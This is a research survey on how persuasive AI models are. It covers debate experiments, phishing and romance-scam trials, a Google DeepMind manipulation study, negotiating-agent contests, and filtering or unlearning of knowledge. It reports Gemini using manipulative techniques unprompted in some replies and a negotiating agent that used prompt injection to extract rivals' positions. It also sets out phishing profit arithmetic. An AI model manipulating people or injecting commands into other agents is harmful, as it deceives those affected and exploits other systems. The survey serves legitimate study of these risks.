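Participants also rated their partners on seven techniques that might increase giving, such as helping the donor make a specific plan or asking for a small commitment before a larger one. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions called for only one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

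### Better strategies or faster arguments

The AI's lead could come from knowing better ways to persuade, or from delivering ordinary arguments faster than a person can type them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by including a version of the AI that matched the elite debaters' message length and writing speed.

Getting the length right took some effort, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using

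target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 halfway through, its target for the remaining half would be 41.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
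| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | 0 |

The slowed AI did no better than coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human to them.

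Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also mattered more than the number of words in an analysis that included both.

Adding more claims has diminishing returns. Assuming the unrestricted AI's effect was 13.9 points, the slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points with 12 claims, or 0.8 per claim. The next 25 claims added 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 each.

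This evidence favours the explanation from speed, but it does not show why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or more claims may increase the chance that one appeals to the particular listener. In the last case, the AI would not need to know in advance which argument suits the listener, because it could search for one by trying many on the person instead of on a predictor.

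Accuracy seems to matter little for persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims, and participants reported learning as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A swindler could therefore benefit from making many claims without ensuring that any are true.

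The comparison at human speed may disadvantage both the model and the people. If short messages suit people better than a model that normally writes long ones, the tie understates the knowledge stored in the model. But the platform also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Apart from the slowed AI, the evidence on claims is correlational, and a group's average number of claims may partly reflect how knowledgeable or diligent its members are.

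Reading the conversations might reveal whether the AI used techniques that people don't have, but outsiders can read only 24 of them. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow researchers to share the rest with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who had both the transcripts and the measured changes in attitude could use them to train a more persuasive model.

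### What a tie with experts implies

To match coached debaters at the same length and speed, a model still has to produce expert-level arguments. The debaters had researched the issues and practised, while a user can get arguments of similar quality by asking the model. These arguments are extractable by the working definition, because each reply takes one query and the replies persuade people.

The tie does not suggest that the models know secret techniques. Under the mixture account, we would expect a tie when both sides write the same amount, though these models were assistants, not pure predictors. The result also covers only ten policy questions, on which even elite debaters and experienced canvassers achieved similar effects. Because skill made little difference between people on this task, the task is poorly suited to detecting exceptional skill in a model.

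Speed also depends on stored knowledge, but this is knowledge of the subject rather than of what moves people. To make 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes, a model needs many facts about a topic such as housing or taxes, and has to select the ones that support its side. As with o3 in the policy game, a model could therefore persuade well with little knowledge of its listeners.

A difference in strategy is harder to rule out in the donation experiment, because it did not include a slowed AI and nobody knows how much of the 14.7-pence gap would remain at human speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. The explanation for the attitude results may therefore not apply to donations.

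### What coaching passed on

The coaching tool came close to testing whether people can learn the model's strategies. It let elite debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After coaching, they trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points instead of 6.0.

Taken at face value, these figures split the original gap into two parts. Slowing the AI to human speed reduced its lead over the uncoached debaters by 4.2 points, to about 1.8. Coaching gained the debaters 1.9 points, nearly the same amount as the remaining lead. The AI's advantage may therefore have come mostly from saying more than people could in the same time, and to a lesser extent from what it said, which skilled people could learn.

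This calculation compares separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to receive coaching. The debaters also received feedback on how persuasive they had been for the first time, having practised without it before the first experiment. Some of the gain could come from that feedback or from experience, rather than from strategies learned from the model. After coaching, the debaters wrote only slightly longer messages and took longer to reply.

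Beginners might gain more from coaching than debaters who already argue well, and suggestions during a conversation might help more than lessons beforehand. The four experiments didn't test either possibility. For a user who simply relays the model's words, the slowed AI gives a rough idea of what is possible when typing them by hand, and the unrestricted AI gives a rough idea of what is possible when pasting them.

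### Single messages and older models

Earlier research found no general advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The combined Hedges' g was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this would be a half-point lead for AI, and a 6-point lead would be well outside the interval.

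The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later models may be more persuasive, as the newer release of GPT-4o was in the large British study.

The format of the comparisons probably matters too. In seven of the 12, people read a single message, and in five of those it had fewer than 200 words. Writing quickly doesn't help a model if everyone's message is equally short. If speed explains AI's advantage, we would expect near-equal results here, which is consistent with the tie between coached debaters and the slowed AI.

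Sampling error could not explain about 76 percent of the variation between the 12 results. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and subject together, conversations favoured AI by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did. But in the same analysis, the GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns, since it estimates six quantities from 12 results.

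Models do not always persuade better than humans in conversation either. In that meta-analysis, the estimates for Claude, politics and conversation add up to a difference of −0.015, which is practically zero. Two experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall into this category, and they included nearly half of all participants. The meta-analysis therefore does not show whether the later lead comes from newer models, the instruction to use facts or the choice of human opponents.

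### Quizzes with paid persuaders

A model can look more persuasive than it is when it is compared with human persuaders who have no reason to try hard. In the policy game with o3, Moore and colleagues therefore paid human persuaders $1 for each target they won over, on top of $15 an hour. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had to argue for.

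In a quiz, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

In the study, people followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and motivated lay persuaders 59.9 percent. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one. People given arguments for the right answer were more accurate than people who worked alone, by 12.2 points when the arguments came from Claude and by 7.8 when they came from humans.

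A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no statistically significant overall lead over human persuaders. People followed DeepSeek 62.6 percent of the time and humans 59.3 percent of the time on the same types of question. DeepSeek did lead by 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers. The comparison with humans is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human.

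Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, while human persuaders stayed at the same level. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. Experience with a human who argued for a wrong answer had no such effect. A persuader who needs to succeed only once would keep most of the advantage, but one who has to persuade the same person repeatedly may lose it.

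Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for Claude's lead. It used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and their statistical analysis linked these words to its success. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers contradict this, because the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans and still won. Length may also have contributed to Claude's lead in the quiz, where it wrote about 70 words per question and humans wrote only 14. In the joint analysis, word count contributed an estimated 4.8 points and maximizers 1.4, but the word-count estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

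### Debates and everyday conversations

Persuasion is harder when an opponent can answer back. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters judged every debate without knowing which side was the AI. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score.

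Raters scored the model higher than humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. This again suggests that the model argues about as well as experienced people, though one hundred debates are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The result also doesn't measure uplift on listeners' beliefs, because raters judged a contest in which both sides spoke. In a private chat, only the person being persuaded can rebut the AI.

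*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares human and AI partners in more natural conversations, and also compares conversations with one-off messages. The participants discussed controversial topics in Hebrew. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the AI and human partners were equally persuasive, even when people knew they were talking to an AI.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that ended early and is easy to misread as evidence against AI persuasion. In it, 1,523 Americans gave their views on proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, participants either had no conversation or spent three minutes talking with a model. Some models were told to argue for one side, some behaved as they normally would, and one presented both sides.

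The researchers recruited people in groups of 500, up to a planned maximum of 2,000. After each group, they calculated the chance that continuing would show a significant effect for models not instructed to take sides, and their preregistered rule was to stop if it fell below 20 percent. After about 1,500 participants the chance was practically zero, so they stopped "for futility". These models had shifted answers 0.2 percentage points away from the side they normally lean to, and the data ruled out the smallest effect the researchers had considered meaningful.

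Models instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, and their effect was 10.6 percentage points larger than that of uninstructed models. Both conditions used the same models, so the difference came from the instruction.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI persuades better than people do. It also measured opinions only once, right after the chat, and a three-minute conversation may be too short for a weak influence to appear. Aldahoul and colleagues leave open whether small effects could build up if someone uses the same assistant every day.

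### Months later and outside the survey

Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants from all four of their experiments, and 2,782 people from the first three rated their attitudes again. This was five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect right after the chat | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
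|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

At the follow-up, the AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, though return rates were similar for AI and human conversations.

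A lasting effect makes it less likely that participants just told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. How much a faded effect matters depends on when people act. A campaign that changes minds ten months before an election would keep very little of its advantage, while one that does so the day before could keep most of it. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, though the charity kept the first donations.

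The conditions of these experiments favour persuasion in general. Participants earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay in the conversation, whereas someone who gets an unexpected political message can ignore it. The AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but every subgroup consisted of people who had signed up for online studies. Reaching people and holding their attention may limit a real campaign more than the quality of its arguments.

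All the conversations were in writing, where an AI gains most from its speed. A 294-word message takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute, however quickly a model generates it. If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, that lead should be smaller on the phone, though a voice could also raise or lower trust in ways that text does not.

The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. A friend, doctor or colleague may need far fewer facts to persuade because the listener already trusts them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, whom they did not test as groups, might do better than the debaters and canvassers.

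## Measured uplift in fraud, manipulation and negotiation

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people could tell that their partner was arguing for something, and they lost nothing by listening. Fraud usually fails as soon as the victim recognises it, so a fraudulent message has to persuade without arousing suspicion. The long, fact-filled replies that gave AI its lead over debaters might well make a victim suspicious. Some frauds also depend on trust that takes weeks to build, but the conversations in these experiments lasted about 15 minutes.

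Negotiation differs in another way, because the other side is also trying to gain something. It can bluff, withhold information or walk away, and it may change its behaviour once it expects a certain tactic. If a landlord suspects that tenants ask a model for the lowest rent he would accept, he can start by asking for more.

Researchers also cannot ethically defraud people, so they measure clicks on harmless links, agreement to harmless requests and decisions about small sums of money.

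### Phishing emails

Phishing means posing as a legitimate sender to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing adds facts about the recipient. Two trials by overlapping teams compared emails from language models with emails that experts designed by hand. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested GPT-4 against the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

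| Email | GPT-4 trial (2023) | Claude trial (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19–28% | 12% |
| Model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Expert design | 69–79% | 54% |
| Model combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues describe the model's result as a significant improvement on the year before, but the two "model alone" groups differ because the 2024 model worked from a long template in which the researchers had included the V-Triad and other established principles of persuasion. The 2023 group that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad is therefore a closer match, and the 2024 model did not clearly improve on that group's result. The experts' emails also did worse in 2024, so the trials probably differed in their recipients or emails as well as their models.

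The 2024 trial randomly assigned 101 participants, recruited mainly around universities, to the four groups. Each group had about 25 people, so although the model and the experts tied, their true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

Participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. After a review by the university's ethics board, the researchers did not tell participants that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers were tracking clicks. Clicking led to a survey, and the researchers explained the deception to everyone at the end.

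The model also had information that the experts did not use. An automated search compiled a profile of each participant, and the model wrote a separate email from each profile, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The search found accurate and useful information in 88 percent of cases. Participants gave personal relevance as a reason for trust in about 40 percent of survey answers about the model's emails, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email. The model could therefore have tied with the experts despite having less knowledge of persuasion, because it had more information about each recipient.

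The fourth group's result does suggest that the model could apply persuasion principles well. In this group, a person could correct the model's email before it was sent. The editors changed the text of 48 percent of emails, mostly by a word or two, but never saw a need to make an email more persuasive. The click rate hardly rose. This doesn't show that the model would have chosen those principles without the template.

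### Cheaper emails

The trial gives clearer evidence that automation saves labour. The researchers found the information and wrote the email by hand for four targets, which took an average of 34 minutes per target. The automated system did both for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues estimate the revenue from an email as

revenue = p × q × m,

where p is the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m the average payment. With p at 54 percent, q at 2.35 percent and m at $136, an email brings in $1.73. Their calculation allows half an hour for each expert email, which costs $2.74 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, so the expert loses about a dollar. An automated email costs about 14 cents, including one minute of human time, and makes a profit of $1.59. The fraud becomes profitable even though the model persuades no better than the expert.

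These figures depend on weak assumptions. The value of q comes from ordinary online marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. It also counts half an hour of expert time for every email, although one email served all 25 people in the expert group. Divided among those 25 people, the expert's time would cost 11 cents per person, slightly less than the automated email. The saving is therefore large only if each recipient needs a different message, which is probably true when a fraudster targets people with little in common.

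### Larger and older groups

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about the writing itself. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 staff and student workers at a large American public university, through the system its security team already used for such tests. The emails seemed to come from inside the university, which is what "lateral" means. Language models wrote some and communications professionals wrote others.

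Overall, the models' emails and the professionals' were equally effective. The models' emails did about as well when the apparent sender was a supervisor, and significantly better when the message referred to current events. The study used a handful of templates for thousands of people, so individual profiles are unlikely to explain the models' performance. The models had evidently learned enough about workplace messages to match skilled writers. But the professionals worked in communications, not fraud, and a trusted sender makes an email more persuasive whoever writes it. Among 34 people who had entered their login details, the main reasons for responding included the sender's identity, relevance and urgency.

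Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked a link. An ethics board had approved the study, and each click immediately opened a page explaining it. The trial shows that some older people respond to such messages, but it cannot measure uplift over a human writer because it included no human-written emails. The volunteers may also have been unusually cautious, because they had consented to a behavioural study on emails and received up to three within a few days.

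### When personal details help

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personal data separately from that of the writer by using the same model, GPT-4o, and varying the information it was given. The model wrote simulated phishing emails from four levels of information. The first level gave only the recipient's workplace, and the next three added their name and job title, then their duties, then a coworker and a shared project. The participants, 180 American workers, supplied these details themselves and knew that every email was simulated phishing. They said how convincing each email was and what they would do.

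Each additional level raised the convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of choosing to click by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of 35 model-written emails, where suspicion fell as personalisation rose (correlation −0.49). Both studies measured judgments, and people may behave differently in their own inboxes.

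The value of personal data to a fraudster depends on its accuracy, because errors arouse suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of people are suspicious of an email without personal details and 20 percent of the rest comply, for a total of 14 percent. A correct detail raises compliance among the unsuspicious to 30 percent, for a total of 21 percent. A wrong detail makes 60 percent suspicious and leaves compliance among the rest at 20 percent, for a total of 8 percent. Adding the detail increases total compliance only if it is correct more than about 46 percent of the time.

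Personalisation added little in the political experiments, but a message that claims to come from someone's workplace has to fit that workplace. The facts needed to personalise it come from the user or a web search, so refusing to supply a persuasion strategy would not remove the advantage of personalisation.

### A week of messages from a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 32 people, 22 of whom completed the study. Those 22 texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were people, but one was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such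 as summaries.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46 percent) installed the agent's app, and four (18 percent) installed the human partner's. Participants also reported more trust in the agent than in the human partner (p = 0.007).

The difference in installations is less certain. Since every participant received both requests, the right test compares those who installed only the agent's app with those who installed only the human's. The difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level in an exact test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The apps also differed, since the human partner's was a puzzle game and the agent's was a productivity tool.

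The comparison is also weak evidence about experienced criminals, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that the staff lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people forced into scamming.

Both partners followed a plan the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks, so the model did not have to devise the overall strategy. The agent was instructed to write messages of 10 to 30 words and it waited before replying, so the volume of its arguments does not explain its success either. Participants described it as an attentive listener and sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages. Some of this attentiveness may come from assistant training, since a pure predictor asked to play a stranger might instead imitate the many people who reply late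 or lose interest. The agent also never tired, and a separate part of the software restarted the conversation when it lapsed.

An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers screened participants for distress, excluded romantic conversation, links and media, and reviewed the chats twice a day. Afterwards they told participants about the agent and offered to delete their data. They reported no harm and have not published the agent's code.

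### Reports from scam compounds

Evidence about real romance-baiting scams comes from field reports, not trials. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making first contact and building trust.

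From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. None of the accounts described a model running the whole scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. The operations also left the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled people.

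These accounts show that criminals find the models useful, but not how much more money they take as a result. Most of the reported uses save labour or overcome a language barrier. Having a model draft a reply from the chat history is closer to asking it for strategy, but the operations already had scripts and training for that. They were reluctant to trust a model with the final stage, which suggests they did not think it would manipulate people better than their own specialists.

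### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

A phishing trial measures the combined effect of everything that might make a message effective. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation more directly. They distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it. The two can differ because a model could manipulate constantly without success, or persuade many people with honest reasons.

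Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India covered public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The model had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques under one prompt, and only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent facts under the other.

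A second language model measured propensity by checking every reply in the public policy chats for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies under the manipulative prompt and in 8.8 percent under the goal-only prompt.

To measure efficacy, the researchers asked participants to rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after, then offered them a chance to act. Participants could give up part of a bonus to support a cause, make an investment or get a trial of a supplement. The funds, supplements and organisations were fictitious, which the researchers explained afterwards. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

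| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both prompts beat the cards | Both prompts beat the cards | None |
| Investments | Manipulative prompt beat goal-only, and both beat the cards | Both prompts beat the cards | Both prompts beat the cards |
| Health | Goal-only prompt did worse than the cards | Manipulative prompt beat goal-only and the cards | None |

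More frequent use of manipulative techniques (propensity) often did not come with greater persuasion (efficacy). In the policy chats, the manipulative prompt more than tripled the use of these techniques but did not detectably increase persuasion. The prompt had an advantage on one measure for investments and one for health, but the researchers did not count techniques in those chats. Results from India differed from those from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an average across countries may not describe any of them well.

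Participants changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings and sources of information. These correlations do not show that the techniques caused the difference. For example, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

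The 8.8 percent figure is the most informative about stored strategy because the model used manipulative techniques when given only a goal. A user can therefore obtain these techniques without naming them. The persuasion results are less informative because the study had no human persuaders. Chatting did better than a fixed set of cards in several cases, but a chat can answer questions and supply more arguments, and either could explain the difference without any manipulation.

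### Contests between negotiating agents

The largest test of negotiation tactics used language models on both sides. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, and 253 people from more than 50 countries entered. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

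In the chair negotiation, one side could gain money only at the other's expense. The lease and job offer negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. The researchers therefore measured how much value each agent claimed for itself and how much the two sides created together. They also rated how warm and dominant each set of instructions was.

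Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall, but fewer than other agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less value with the other side.

Points per deal and points overall differ because some negotiations fail. Suppose a failed negotiation earns zero points, a warm agent reaches a deal 80 percent of the time and earns 50 points per deal, and a dominant agent reaches one 60 percent of the time and earns 60. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the dominant one 36. If the dominant agent reached a deal 70 percent of the time, it would average 42, more than the warm agent. Which tactic is better therefore depends on how many deals the dominant agent loses.

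Knowledge of negotiation theory seems to have helped. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare as textbooks recommend, by working out its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and several strategies before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81 percent of negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. The other agents also rated it highly as a partner. But its instructions also called for step-by-step reasoning and protected its plans from the other side, so one cannot attribute its results to the theory alone.

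Every agent used the same model, so the differences between them came from the instructions people wrote. The winner's success shows that GPT-4o-mini could carry out textbook advice that it applied less well under other instructions. The model may have learned that advice from its training data, but the contest does not show that it would have given the advice if asked for a strategy.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, placing commands in its messages that made other models reveal their positions. It then pressed them with a well-known bargaining question. Its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent. Prompt injection has no equivalent against people, so a high score against other models can reflect knowledge of how models fail rather than how people bargain.

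### Bargaining with people

The MIT contest also had people negotiate with the agents. When Vaccaro and colleagues reported their results, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, but the researchers were still collecting data and gave no figures for how much value the agents gained from people. They found a correlation of 0.54 between agents' and people's ratings of the negotiation experience. This gives some reason to expect that warmth would also please human partners, but people who enjoy a negotiation do not necessarily concede more.

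*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and models playing the same trading game in separate groups. In groups of three, 216 Americans traded chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and could keep their profit from one of two games as a bonus. Groups of language models then played games with the same starting chips. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the human and model groups made similar total profits. The models made cautious offers that their partners usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

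Even with similar totals, a model might do worse than a person in a mixed group. A model loses little by making cautious offers when the other players are just as accommodating, but a person who noticed the habit could hold out for better terms. The games also reveal little about persuasive language, since a player can profit through well-calculated trades alone. CICERO likewise won at Diplomacy more through strategy than persuasion.

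*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) notes that studies rarely compare models with people in matched negotiations. Companies have begun using automated negotiators without such evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using a system from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Even a system with ordinary negotiating skill would have been an improvement, because the alternative was often no negotiation.

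## Removing the knowledge and what removal costs the predictor

To keep users from extracting persuasive strategies, a developer could try to build a model that doesn't contain them. This approach is most attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can train such a model to stop refusing but can't extract a strategy it never learned.

Data filtering, the most direct method, removes chosen material from the training data before the model is trained. Developers can drop whole documents or only the relevant words. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Developers could also train a narrow model on data generated for a few subjects, so that it is never trained to answer questions about persuasion.

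Researchers have tested filtering and unlearning on biology, medicine, foreign languages and arithmetic. No published experiment seems to have removed knowledge of persuasion, manipulation or theory of mind from a language model and measured what the model could still do. The closest is probably *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), but it studies deceptive behaviour by models, and a model that never deceives its user could still tell the user how to deceive someone else. The case for or against removing knowledge of persuasion therefore depends on how similar it is to the knowledge that researchers have removed.

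### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used harmless knowledge of related subjects, such as virology and laboratory techniques.

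The filter first checked each training document against a list of key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on these subjects. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the list, which was 8.4 percent of the main training data. Running the classifier added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

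A model can score above chance on the standard test of this knowledge without having the knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model rated each answer separately and so could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

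The filtered models were also hard to retrain, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which the researchers concede is not much. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training material, since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

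The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. *UnUnlearning* (2024) similarly argues that even perfect unlearning does not prevent a model from acting on knowledge that a user supplies again in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues could block this use of the prompt by adding circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

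The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biology documents with false content, then added the results to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores. Even if the method worked, it would be a poor choice for an honest Predictor, because it means deliberately teaching the model falsehoods.

### Filtering single words

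Dropping a long document because of one paragraph wastes the rest of it, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

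Rathi and Radford measured the damage by how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly. For their largest model, replacing the tokens was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, and filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering made them slightly worse at biology but not at other sciences.

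A filtered model might still need to recognize questions about the removed subject, for example to decline them. Rathi and Radford trained probes on the models' activations to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds at similar rates.

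The filtered models were much worse at telling fields of medicine apart, such as neurology and infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. This is enough to recognise a medical question, but not to distinguish one medical question from another.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from one they already have. Many unlearning methods train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else.

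The effects of unlearning often do not last. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open model whose initial accuracy on the material to be forgotten was 78.9 percent. One method lowered this to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the settings, but one round of fine-tuning on the same material brought it back to about 77 percent.

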